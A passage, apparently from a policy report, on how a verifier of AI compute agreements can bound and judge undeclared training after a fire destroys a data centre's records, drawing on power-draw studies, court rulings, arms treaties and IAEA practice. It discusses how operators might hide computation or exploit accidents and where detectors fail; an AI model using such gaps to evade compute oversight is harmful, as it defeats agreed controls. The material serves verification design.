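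Cooling power varies with the weather. Meta planned for 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical equipment on each three-megawatt switchboard, but demand briefly exceeded such estimates in summer. The full-load figure is also uncertain if it comes from the manufacturer's ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) found that H100s in a sustained stress test drew about 7% less power than their rating.

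| Assumption | Accelerators' worth of unexplained power | Most operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power proportional to work, 70 MW at full load | 17,900 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 MW idle load, all included in the declared 35 MW | 25,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 MW idle load, with 35 MW covering only the accelerators doing declared work | 15,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Hot month, with 3 MW more cooling than assumed | 15,700 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
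| Cold month, with 3 MW less cooling than assumed | 20,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| True full load of 65 MW | 19,200 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

All six results are above 10²⁵, so none of these uncertainties would rule out a run at the threshold. The type of chip matters more. Ardestani and colleagues expected Nvidia's newer GB200s to do 1.9 times as much computing as H100s on the same 150 megawatts. At that ratio, GB200s could have done 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations with the unexplained power.

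To bring the first estimate below the threshold, the operator would have to account for about another 11.5 megawatts, and checkpoints might help it do so. For example, two checkpoints stored at another site might show that a model with 200 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) processed 10 trillion tokens of training data during the 30 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this run would account for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would leave about 0.7 × 10²⁵ unexplained, but still 1.4 × 10²⁵ under the highest estimate in the table.

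A checkpoint doesn't show where the training took place, so the verifier should check that the operator has not already counted the same run at another site, and that the burned building's power use fits the run's start, end and interruptions. The verifier can also have parts of the run repeated from the saved checkpoints, as in Shavit's scheme.

### If the declared work used less energy than claimed

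The calculation above takes the 35 megawatts on trust. If the declared work needed only 25, another 10 megawatts was available for something else, and the meter would show the same total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this problem on Nvidia A100s. They divided the metered energy into three parts:

metered energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (undeclared operations × energy per undeclared operation) + overhead

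The meter records only total energy use. In one set of tests, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of differences in number format. Even within a single format, it varied by a factor of two. The verifier therefore has to allow for the most energy the declared work could plausibly have used. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have powered undeclared work. The amount of undeclared work is limited by both this spare energy and the machine time left over, whichever allows less.

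The table gives the worst case as a share of what the chip could have computed in the same period. Each row assumes the verifier knows everything in the row above and something more.

| What the verifier knows | Most undeclared work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The metered energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 34% |
| That any undeclared work resembled the language-model calculations they measured | 7.1% |
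| That the chip was in use throughout, with data in its memory | 5.9% |

The first figure, 116%, exceeds 100% because undeclared work might use a faster number format. It may be too pessimistic, since it combines several worst cases that might not occur together. But in test runs with matching total energy, undeclared work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true limit is between 41% and 116%.

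Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the chip originally ran at. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for checking this independently is ready for use, and without one the limit stays at around 100%. After a fire, the verifier would also need a surviving transcript of the work.

These percentages come from tests of individual A100s, and the study gives no equivalent figures for a whole building. If the 41% applied to the example site, it would amount to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, even if declared work appeared to account for all the power used. The verifier should therefore rely on the simpler bound only after checking how much energy the declared work needed.

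### Identifying the work from physical signals

Several experiments in 2026 tried to identify what a chip or data centre was doing from physical signals. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) both used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply to a whole facility.

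In the table, inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot's users.

| Study | Hardware and workloads | Result | What someone must record before the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia GPU models; 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work | 98.2% accuracy; 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases | Readings from each chip, once a second |
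| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 930 undisguised recordings covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy; caught the hardest disguised training 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Current at each chip's power cable |
| Kimpson | One H200; 23.4 hours of training, inference, idling and non-AI work | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of disguised training | Current at the chip, plus earlier recordings of its permitted work |
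| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility running training or inference | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Power at the site's supply, at least twice a second |

None of these methods works on ordinary billing data. The simulated detector identifies training by its power swings, which repeat about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. It needs readings that each cover half a second or less, and detection fell to 32% when each covered a full second. A 15-minute billing interval would average about 900 swings into a single reading, so the pattern would be lost.

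A verifier could put a faster meter outside the building, though, where a fire is less likely to reach it. Two readings a second would need less than a megabyte of storage a day, so the verifier could keep years of them and search them after a disaster. This would be the cheapest of the four methods to prepare. But the evidence for it comes from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked their model of inference against real power measurements.

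Some inference and non-AI workloads can produce a similar rhythm, so detecting one doesn't prove that training took place. The rhythm can also be missing when training did take place. At the Meta site, engineers run filler calculations on the accelerators to smooth out the power swings, which removes the training pulses from the site's power use. These calculations consume energy without doing useful work, so an operator that uses them should document how much energy they consume.

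The readings from the chips are more informative, if the operator has sent them off site. At four bytes each, nine readings a second from each of 50,000 accelerators would come to about 156 gigabytes a day, a tiny fraction of the 400 terabytes estimated earlier for Shavit's snapshots. However, the operator's software collects the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if tamper-resistant hardware protects those readings.

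Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would also raise many false alarms. It mistook about 3% of other work for training. If it did so for 3% of each accelerator's 30-second windows at a site with 50,000 accelerators that only served chatbot users, it would raise more than four million false alarms a day. A verifier would have to look for large groups of chips that appeared to be training for hours or days.

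The verifier can own a current probe, so it doesn't have to trust the operator's software. But someone must install a probe at each chip, and each of the two probe studies tested only one GPU. Kimpson's method compares the current with earlier recordings of permitted work on the same chip. Nobody can make those recordings after the chip has burned. They also need to cover several days, because in one check the method flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days when it had recordings from only one day.

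An alarm from Kimpson's method means that the work differed from the declaration, but the difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, the method flagged non-AI work almost continuously, as well as a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged.

### What the work was for

With only meter readings and invoices, a verifier can put a limit on how much computation is missing but often can't learn what it was for. Even proof that it was training would not show whether any run exceeded the threshold. It might have been one run at nearly twice the threshold, or 20 permitted runs at about a tenth of the threshold each. Both would use the same total energy, and the simulated detector can't measure the size of a run.

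Staff may be the best remaining source. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI development. Engineers who had spent a month on a run with 17,900 accelerators would remember what the run was for. The verifier could interview them separately and compare their accounts with the surviving invoices and job records.

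Interviews are weaker evidence at a state-run site, where employees may not be free to talk. No one can remember what each accelerator did each hour, either. If the checkpoints and training data burned along with the logs, even an honest operator might be able to describe the model it was training but not prove it.

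## How courts, arms treaties and nuclear inspectors treat accidental losses

A verifier may still be unable to fill a gap in the records after checking meters, invoices and saved models, and it then needs a rule for what to conclude. Other institutions have dealt for decades with claims that an accident destroyed documents, weapons or uranium that someone had to account for. The table compares the rules of American and French courts, two arms treaties from the end of the Cold War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

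| Rules | Who must report a loss | Deadline | Who has to show what | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, Rule 37(e) | The rule has no separate reporting duty | None | The court must find intent before it presumes that lost data was unfavourable | The court can only repair the harm to the other side |
| French courts, OVHcloud cases | Not at issue | Not at issue | The supplier must show an outside cause; the customer must prove what it lost | The supplier stays liable, but the customer gets nothing for unproven losses |
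| START (nuclear missiles and bombers) | The country that lost the weapon | Five days | Approximate or assumed details are enough for the notice | Inspections and a joint commission |
| CFE (tanks, artillery, aircraft) | The country that lost the weapon | Seven days, then 90 days for documents | The owner must supply evidence of the accident | The loss does not count towards required cuts |
| IAEA safeguards | The state | Without delay | The state must account for its material | The IAEA can report that it is unable to verify |

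### American courts: reasonable steps and intent

In an American civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant emails, logs and files. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court may do when one side has lost electronic data. The legal blog e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the current version, from 2015, with the note in which the drafting committee explained it. A court works through these questions in order:

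1. Did the party have a duty to keep the data, because it was in a lawsuit or could reasonably expect one?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is the data impossible to restore or replace from other sources?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data?

If the answer to question 1, 2 or 3 is no, the court can't impose anything under this rule.

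The committee listed a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack as events that can cause a loss despite reasonable steps. But it added that courts may need to consider how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them. An AI operator would find it hard to claim it didn't know the risks, because the fires at Strasbourg and Daejeon were widely reported and both destroyed data whose owners had no copy elsewhere.

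Cost is a more plausible defence. The committee accepted that preserving data can be extremely expensive, and that a party may choose a cheaper method if it works nearly as well. This defence would be weak for the example site with 50,000 accelerators, because storing the copies would cost a tiny fraction of what the accelerators did. A university with a few hundred chips and no spare staff might have a better case.

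Courts look for replacements for lost data before they consider penalties. The committee wanted no further measures if the party could restore the data or the other side could get it from someone else. It also wanted the recovery effort to match the importance of the data, so a court should not order an expensive search for marginal records. A verifier could likewise impose no penalty for burned logs if the operator's checkpoints and customer invoices filled the gap, and could decide that a gap of ten accelerators does not justify months of reconstruction.

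If nothing can replace the data, the court asks how much the loss harmed the other side. The committee deliberately left open who has to prove this, since it may be unfair to make a party prove the importance of data it never saw. Verifiers would face the same problem after most fires, because they would not have seen the lost records.

The court may then order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as excluding a piece of evidence that the lost data might have contradicted. In an AI case, the operator might offer its own monthly summary of how the chips in a burned hall had been used. If the only records that could have exposed errors in the summary were in that hall, the verifier could reasonably disregard the summary.

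#### When a court may assume the worst

A court may impose the most severe measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data. It may then presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it (an adverse inference), tell a jury to presume this, dismiss the case or give judgment for the other side. The committee advised against these measures, even where intent is proven, if the data was relatively unimportant or a milder remedy would be enough.

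Before 2015 some federal courts allowed adverse inferences against parties that had merely been negligent, as in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge*, a well-known 2002 appeals court ruling. The committee rejected this approach for electronic data because data lost through carelessness may have helped the party that lost it.

Suppose, for illustration, that one operator in 20 has done forbidden work, and that half of all operators neglect their backups, whether or not they have done such work. After a fire at a careless operator's site, the chance that the operator had done forbidden work is still one in 20. The operator is at fault for not keeping a copy, but its carelessness is not evidence of what the records contained.

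This argument is weaker if operators with something to hide neglect their backups on purpose, as they might. If 90% of them did so, compared with half of honest operators, the chance that an operator with neglected backups is hiding something would rise from 5% to about 9%. That increase is a reason to investigate further, but it is far from proof.

Courts can demand proof of intent because they have other ways of finding out what happened, such as questioning witnesses under oath and ordering outsiders to produce documents. A treaty body investigating a rival state's data centre might never be able to prove what the operator intended. If there were no consequences without such proof, operators could neglect their off-site copies at little risk. The verifier can avoid this by treating a missing copy as a breach, whatever the operator intended, and deciding separately what the lost records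 probably contained.

Rule 37(e) is also a poor guide to exploited accidents, because it covers only data that really is lost, and an operator that falsely says a fire destroyed its records still has them. The committee left courts free to tell jurors that they may hold it against a party if it fails to present evidence it has at the time of trial. A verifier with proof that a supposedly burned record survives would therefore no longer have to judge whether the operator had taken reasonable steps against fire, only why the operator had withheld the record.

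The rule also doesn't apply to data lost before the duty to keep it began, and the parties to a lawsuit may argue over when that was. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this dispute by requiring operators to keep usage records from the day each accelerator is switched on. It should also say what happens if they don't, because the committee warned courts not to treat a breach of another record-keeping rule as proof that a party acted unreasonably in the lawsuit.

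The 2006 version of the rule generally protected parties from sanctions for data that their systems had deleted automatically in routine, good-faith operation. Under the 2015 version, courts treat routine operation as only one factor, and a party that expects a lawsuit may have to switch automatic deletion off. An operator should likewise suspend automatic deletion in every surviving record store as soon as a disaster happens.

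### French courts: the fire as an excuse

French contract law puts more of the burden on the party that failed to perform. A supplier that breaks a contract owes damages unless it shows that an outside cause was responsible. The usual defence is force majeure, an event beyond the supplier's control that it could not reasonably have foreseen when signing and whose effects it could not have avoided by appropriate measures. OVHcloud used this defence when customers sued over data lost at Strasbourg.

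Whether the customer had bought backups mattered a great deal. Adomos had rented two servers without the backup option, and it lost its case in June 2022 because it was responsible for making its own copies. France Bati Courtage had paid for automatic backups, and the Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole ruled in its favour in January 2023.

OVHcloud's contract listed fires, floods and power cuts among the events that would release it from its obligations. The judges struck out this clause, reasoning that a backup is useful only when something goes wrong, so excusing OVHcloud in every disaster would take away the main thing the customer had paid for. By the same reasoning, if an agreement required off-site copies of usage records in case of fire but excused operators from producing them after one, the requirement would achieve nothing.

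OVHcloud also argued that it had sold only a "local" backup, stored in the same data centre as the original. The judges found no mention of a local backup in the contract or sales material from before the fire. OVHcloud submitted a September 2022 printout of its website that described the different kinds of backup, but the judges gave it no weight because OVHcloud had written or changed the page after the fire. They gave more weight to a 2017 document, also submitted by OVHcloud, which recommended three copies with at least one at another site. Data Center Dynamics' *A poor argument in court won't help your recovery from disaster* quotes the judges' conclusion that keeping every copy in one place "does not respect the state of the art of backup".

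A verifier should likewise give little weight to a backup policy that first appeared after the disaster.

The court rejected one of France Bati Courtage's arguments, that OVHcloud had been grossly negligent over fire safety. France Bati Courtage had cited BEA-RI's investigation of how the fire spread. The judges found it surprising that OVHcloud had built part of the site from recycled shipping containers without automatic extinguishers. But this broke no law, and nobody had proved that it caused the fire or made the damage worse. The court considered the storage of the copies separately.

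#### Bluepad

The court drew that distinction more sharply in March 2023, in the case of Bluepad, whose surviving backup OVHcloud had wiped. Université de Montpellier's *Journée d'actualisation de droit de l'internet* (2024), a set of conference papers, reproduces parts of the ruling. OVHcloud had misinformed Bluepad about where its two servers were, but argued that their location was not part of the contract. The court disagreed because OVHcloud's terms forbade it to move a server from the agreed location without the customer's consent.

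The judges concluded that Bluepad had lost its data because OVHcloud had put the servers in the wrong place, not because of the fire, so force majeure did not apply. If the servers had been in separate buildings, as OVHcloud had said, Bluepad would not have lost both at once. The court also faulted OVHcloud for restarting the recovered server without warning Bluepad. It awarded Bluepad about €145,000, compared with the €679 OVHcloud had offered.

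An operator that misreports where it keeps its usage records would be in a similar position. The fire might be a genuine accident, but it would destroy every copy only because the declared off-site copy was really in the same building. The verifier can prevent this by checking where the copies are during routine inspections, before any records are lost.

#### Proving what burned

France Bati Courtage asked for about €6.5 million and, according to Blocks and Files, received €101,102. Much of the difference came from a lack of evidence. The company claimed for lost web addresses but couldn't show that they had existed or that the fire had destroyed them, so it received nothing for those. It also claimed more than €100,000 for its own employees' time, without saying who had done what work and for how long. The judges allowed five days at €200 a day.

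They also rejected the claim that the company's websites were a total loss. The company had recovered an older version and could have obtained another copy from a contractor, so the court valued the loss at 10% of the websites' book value, or €26,472.

In this lawsuit, the customer had a reason to exaggerate the loss and had to prove it. After a fire at an AI site, the operator may also have a reason to exaggerate, since it no longer has to produce any record it lists as destroyed. The verifier could adopt the court's approach and accept a record as destroyed only if the operator can show that the record existed, that it was in the burned area and that nobody else has a copy. Earlier commitments and a rack plan would help an honest operator show this.

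#### The appeal

The Court of Appeal in Douai reviewed the France Bati Courtage case in April 2025. BTW Media reports that the court again refused to accept the fire as force majeure and again found a breach of contract, but defined the breach differently. It faulted OVHcloud for failing to preserve the finished backup and keep it available to the customer, rather than for failing to keep the backups at a geographically separate site.

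An AI agreement could use either definition, but it would benefit from both. A duty to keep copies in another region is easy to check before a disaster, while a duty to produce the record on request covers failures nobody foresaw, such as a lost encryption key or a clean-up script.

OVHcloud lost the argument about force majeure twice, but the appeal judges restored the contract's limit on damages, which reduced the award to €1,800.48, less than 2% of the original sum. An operator that faced an equally small penalty for a missing off-site copy would save money by not making one.

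### Arms treaties: quick notice and a cap

START, the now-expired 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to keep the other informed about its missiles, launchers and bombers. Under its *Protocol on Notifications*, a country that lost one of these weapons in an accident had to tell the other side within five days and give the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date and, if known, the circumstances.

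Those allowances for uncertainty are sensible, because a navy that loses a submarine may not know exactly where or when it sank. South Korea took 13 days to count the systems that had stopped at Daejeon, so a rule demanding exact figures within five days would lead to late or wrong reports. AI operators could likewise give notice within a few days and mark each figure as known or assumed.

Besides accident notices, the two countries exchanged complete inventories every six months. For missiles on mobile launchers, they also exchanged unique identifiers. When an undeployed missile of this kind moved between sites, its owner had to report its identifier, origin and destination within 48 hours after the journey. If a country claimed to have lost one in an accident, the other could compare the claim with the missile's last reported position.

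Serial numbers and regular commitments could do the same for accelerators. If an operator reported losing 500 chips in one hall, but its previous inventory had placed them in another, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

#### Accidents under the CFE treaty

The CFE treaty of 1990 limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe. Russia has since withdrawn from it, and NATO members have suspended it. Countries above these limits had to destroy or convert the excess, usually at designated sites. A tank had to arrive there with its hull, turret and main gun. Under one permitted method, workers then cut through the gun barrel within 100 millimetres of the breech and removed sections from both sides of the hull.

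A weapon destroyed in an accident could also count towards the required cuts, which created an obvious temptation. A country might report that a tank had burned in a training accident and hide it instead. Section IX of the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* set conditions for such claims:

- The owner had to notify every other member within seven days, giving the type of weapon, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances.
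- Within 90 days of that notice, it had to send documentary evidence, such as an investigation report.
- If anything about the accident was unclear, the weapon did not count as destroyed until the members had resolved the matter.
- Accidents could account for no more than 1.5% of the country's declared maximum holdings in each category.

Section IX did not give other members a right to inspect the wreck, although they could inspect tanks and armoured vehicles being converted for civilian use, and those inspections could not be refused. Accident claims therefore relied mainly on documents, which may be why the negotiators capped such claims.

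Suppose a country had declared 10,000 tanks and had to get rid of 3,000. If 200 burned in accidents, only 150 would count, and it would still have to remove 2,850 in other ways. The rule could be hard on an honest country with bad luck, but other members knew that the country could hide at most 150 tanks by falsely reporting accidents.

A cap on excused gaps could work for AI computation too, but it should be a fixed number of operations, added up across all of an operator's sites and accidents, rather than a percentage of the year. At the example site, 1.5% of a year is about five and a half days, long enough for 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At a site with 200,000 accelerators, each three times as fast, the same percentage would excuse 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for eleven runs at the threshold.

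Within the 90-day deadline, an operator should be able to say which drives burned and which copies survived. Finding the cause may take much longer, as it did at Strasbourg, so the verifier could require the list of lost records by day 90 and allow more time for the report on the cause.

### Nuclear inspectors: accounting for what is left

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, in use since the early 1970s, requires states to keep accounts of their nuclear material and let inspectors check them. If an unusual incident leads a state to believe it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount, it must send the IAEA a special report without delay. It must also send one if damage to a building or container has made unauthorised removal possible, even if nothing seems to be missing. The IAEA can then ask for more details and carry out a special inspection.

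The requirement to report damaged containment would be useful for AI sites. A fire might leave every usage record intact but force guards and monitoring equipment out of a hall for a week. The operator should report that too, because someone could have altered the machines or their logs in the meantime.

The agreement also lets the IAEA's governing board refer a case to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that no material was diverted. The board doesn't have to find that the state diverted any, so it avoids the American courts' problem of having to prove intent. A verifier of AI chips could similarly report, without accusing the operator of anything, that it can't account for a month of computation.

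#### Fukushima

Nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and regular measurements to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. A disaster can break that record in minutes. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactor cores melted at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. The cores had contained 1,496 fuel assemblies, and high radiation has prevented inspectors from counting what remains.

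Japan and the IAEA handled the accessible and inaccessible fuel differently. By the end of 2014, workers had moved the fuel from unit 4's damaged storage pool to a shared pool on the site, where inspectors could check it again. The IAEA could not measure the material in the three melted cores, so it relied on cameras and radiation monitors that would detect any attempt to take fuel out of the buildings. With these in place, it could be reasonably confident that the material was still there.

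After the meltdowns at Fukushima, nobody seriously suspected Japan of causing the accident to hide plutonium, but inspectors still did not simply accept that the fuel was lost. They re-verified what they could and monitored the exits in case any of the rest was removed. The equivalent after a data-centre fire would be to seal the burned hall, check every surviving drive and track any equipment that leaves.

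Monitoring what leaves a site works less well for computation than for nuclear fuel. The melted fuel is heavy, radioactive and still inside the reactor buildings. If the burned AI chips had been used to train a forbidden model, its weights could have been sent off-site over a network weeks before the fire.

#### Iran

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Iran suspended cooperation in early July and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

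In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material at the affected sites, and that checks on the material were long overdue. In February 2026 the IAEA still could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where the uranium was.

Iran still had a duty to account for the uranium, even though it did not cause the damage. It could give credible reasons for delay, including unsafe buildings and the fear that revealing the uranium's location would help an enemy bomb it again. The operators of data centres hit by drones in the Gulf might have had similar fears about telling an outside body where their surviving equipment was. A verifier can accept such reasons for a while, but it learns nothing about the missing material or records by doing so. It should keep the reason for the delay separate from its assessment of what it knows, as the IAEA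 did.

The case also shows the limits of an inspectorate's power. In November 2025 the IAEA's board called on Iran to account for the material without delay, but three months later the agency still could not check it. Inspectors can honestly report that they are "unable to verify", but that finding only matters if governments have agreed how to respond to it.

### Past computation cannot be recounted

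If inspectors regain access to Iran's uranium, they can weigh it, take samples and compare the result with the last inventory. This could close a gap of many months in their knowledge within weeks. Missing missiles and tanks can also turn up again. In each case the object still exists or leaves wreckage, so a later count can correct an earlier mistake.

After a fire, a verifier can recount the accelerators but not the computation they did, because computation leaves nothing to count once it ends. The burned chips would look the same whatever they had computed.

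Nuclear inspectors can sometimes reconstruct past activity as well. North Korea had declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but samples the IAEA analysed in 1992 indicated that it had done so several times. Scientists can also measure changes in the graphite of some old reactors to estimate how much plutonium the reactors produced over their lifetimes. These methods work because nuclear reactions permanently alter the materials around them, but no comparable test can reveal which calculations a chip has performed.

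The nearest equivalent is the trained model. If investigators find undeclared weights, they can estimate how much computation it took to produce them. But weights are easy to copy, hide and delete, so failing to find them proves very little.

This difference affects how much of each system a verifier can borrow. Early notice, documentary evidence and a cap on excused losses transfer well. The CFE rule that a claim stays open until every ambiguity is resolved does not. A tank may eventually be found, but a lost record of computation may have no substitute, so an honest operator could remain under suspicion indefinitely. Courts avoid this by ruling on the evidence they have, and an agreement on AI chips would need a deadline for the verifier to do the same.

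## Reaching a finding on the gap that remains

By the deadline, the verifier may know that the fire was real and probably accidental, but some machines may still be missing and nobody may be able to say what several weeks of computation were for. The verifier then has to estimate from the evidence how likely each of the three explanations is. Its response should depend on those estimates, and also on how much the gap could hide and how much harm a mistake would do.

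### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. The verifier starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

new probability = old probability × chance of the evidence under that explanation ÷ sum of these products for all the explanations

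The starting figures here are assumptions. An accident destroys all of a site's records once in 2,000 site-years, the rate used earlier, and one in 50 of these accidents happens to an operator that exploits it. For each site, the yearly chance is therefore 0.00049 for an accident that the operator doesn't exploit and 0.00001 for one that it does. The assumed yearly chance of a staged loss is 0.00005, or once in 20,000 site-years.

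Nobody has measured the last two figures. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear monitoring systems, too few to estimate a rate.

The three chances add up to 0.00055. Once a site has reported a total loss, dividing each chance by that total gives 89% for an accidental loss, 2% for an exploited accident and 9% for a staged loss. Three pieces of evidence then arrive:

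- The fire happened in the week before a scheduled yearly audit. An accident has a one in 52 chance of falling in that week. If half of all staged losses do, the timing is 26 times likelier under staging.
- A public investigator finds that a battery failed. This finding is 20 times less likely if someone staged the loss.
- The salvage count is a tenth short of the declared number of accelerators. The assumed chance of such a shortfall is 0.05 after an accidental loss, 0.5 after an exploited accident and 0.3 after a staged loss.

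| After learning of | Accidental loss | Exploited accident | Staged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event itself | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| The timing | 27% | 1% | 72% |
| The battery failure | 87% | 2% | 12% |
| The salvage shortfall | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The timing makes staging look likely, but the battery finding almost entirely offsets that evidence. The odds stay at 49 to one in favour of an accidental loss over an exploited accident until the salvage count comes in.

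#### Changing the assumptions

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows the result after all three pieces of evidence.

| Changed assumption | Accidental loss | Exploited accident | Staged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Accidents happen once in 1,000 site-years | 62% | 13% | 25% |
| Accidents happen once in 25,000 site-years | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| Exploited accidents and staged losses swap starting chances | 46% | 47% | 7% |
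| Only 10% of staged losses fall in the week before an audit | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| The battery finding is only 5 times less likely under staging | 23% | 5% | 73% |
| Honest operators come up a tenth short 20% of the time | 80% | 4% | 16% |

The chance of an honest accident ranges from 9% to 80%. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the accident rate. A verifier that reported "a 40% chance of staging" would therefore be claiming far more precision than it had.

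The swapped row matters because exploiting a real accident may well be a more common form of dishonesty than staging one. In that row, an exploited accident is about as likely as an accidental loss, and a staged accident is unlikely.

None of the rows would justify clearing or accusing the operator. But the shortfall makes an honest accident less likely in every row, so it is worth spending more effort on the missing machines. If inspectors found them all under the debris, the estimate would return to the original 87%, 2% and 12%.

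#### Counting evidence once

Multiplying the chances in this way is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the insurer's adjuster copies the investigator's battery finding into the claim file, and a newspaper reports the same finding. A verifier that treated these as three separate findings would divide the weight of a staged loss by 8,000 instead of 20, and would put the probability of a staged loss before the salvage count at 0.03% instead of 12%.

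The same mistake can hurt an honest operator. If two salvage reports rely on the same faulty list of serial numbers, counting the shortfall twice lowers the estimated chance that the loss was accidental from 50% to 13%. Before using a document, the verifier should ask where its author got the information.

Evidence can also be linked through a common cause. Operators may schedule maintenance just before an audit, and maintenance can cause fires, as at Daejeon. If accidents are four times as likely as usual in the week before an audit, the timing multiplies the odds of staging by 6.5 instead of 26, which brings the probability of staging to 39% rather than 72%.

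An operator's choice of which records to hand over is also evidence. Bull and Watson (2017), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, distinguish between what a document shows at face value and what a party's decision to disclose it shows. If an operator hands over recovered logs from six racks and all six were idle, the logs may be genuine, but the verifier should ask whether the operator also recovered logs from busier racks.

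### Possible responses

Even if the records were very probably lost by accident, the verifier still doesn't know what they contained. An operator that had carried out a forbidden run might suffer a real fire and describe the damage truthfully. The size of the gap therefore matters even if the verifier fully believes the operator's account of the damage.

Whether a gap is large depends on the rule. The example site with 50,000 accelerators needs 5.8 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The site could reach the first limit in about 14 hours and the second in about eight minutes. A one-hour gap would therefore be too short for a banned run but long enough for seven runs at the monitoring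 threshold.

| Response | Size of the gap | Precautions and cooperation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the loss | Too small for a forbidden run, even added to earlier gaps | Copies sent on schedule; all surviving records handed over | A small breach may go unnoticed |
| Accept it with closer monitoring | Close to the limit, or large with most of it reconstructed | Good precautions and prompt answers | Inspectors' time and interruptions to work; the past stays unknown |
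| Count the gap as full use | Large enough for a forbidden run | No working off-site copy | An honest operator loses computing time |
| Inspect related sites | Any size, if machines or records are unaccounted for | Incomplete or conflicting answers | Secrets may leak, and other sites are disrupted |
| Draw an adverse inference | Large enough for a forbidden run | Proof that the operator destroyed, withheld or falsified records | A mistake may break the agreement |

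The verifier can combine these responses. An operator with a large gap and missing machines might face both a full-use charge and an inspection of its other sites. The verifier should reduce the charge as the operator recovers records, because otherwise the operator has no reason to pay for recovery.

Closer monitoring can include more frequent random checks or more interviews. Baker and colleagues point out that a focused investigation also burdens the operator, giving it a reason to keep better records. They also cite an arms control study that recommends a standing commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguous events. Such a commission could resolve many gaps before anyone made a formal accusation.

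Research on inspection games, which model an inspector with limited resources facing an operator that may break the rules, gives some guidance on extra visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an operator that can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the operator plans one violation over twelve months, gaining one point if it succeeds and losing one point if it is caught. If both sides play optimally, von Stengel's formula gives the operator an expected gain of 0.85 points when the inspector has one visit available, 0.42 with four and 0.18 with six.

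If the inspector commits in advance to a random schedule, the operator obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. A monitoring programme with a fixed number of visits would therefore lose its effect after the last one. It would be better to leave the number open, or to keep the final visit in reserve until the period ends.

Inspectors visiting related sites should look beyond the addresses the operator has declared. The older nuclear inspection system focused on declared facilities and, as Baker notes, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After a data-centre fire, the verifier might ask to see the operator's warehouses, repair workshops and any site with a recent unexplained rise in power use.

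An adverse inference should be rare. When American federal judges ruled on motions for sanctions over lost evidence, they granted only 28%, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* (2011). A 2015 rule has since made the most severe sanctions for lost electronic data harder to obtain.

### Always counting the gap as full use

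The strictest simple rule would count every missing hour as undeclared work by all the accelerators. An operator could then gain nothing by losing its records, because the computing counted against it would be at least as much as it had hidden. The verifier would not need to prove intent or find the cause of the fire.

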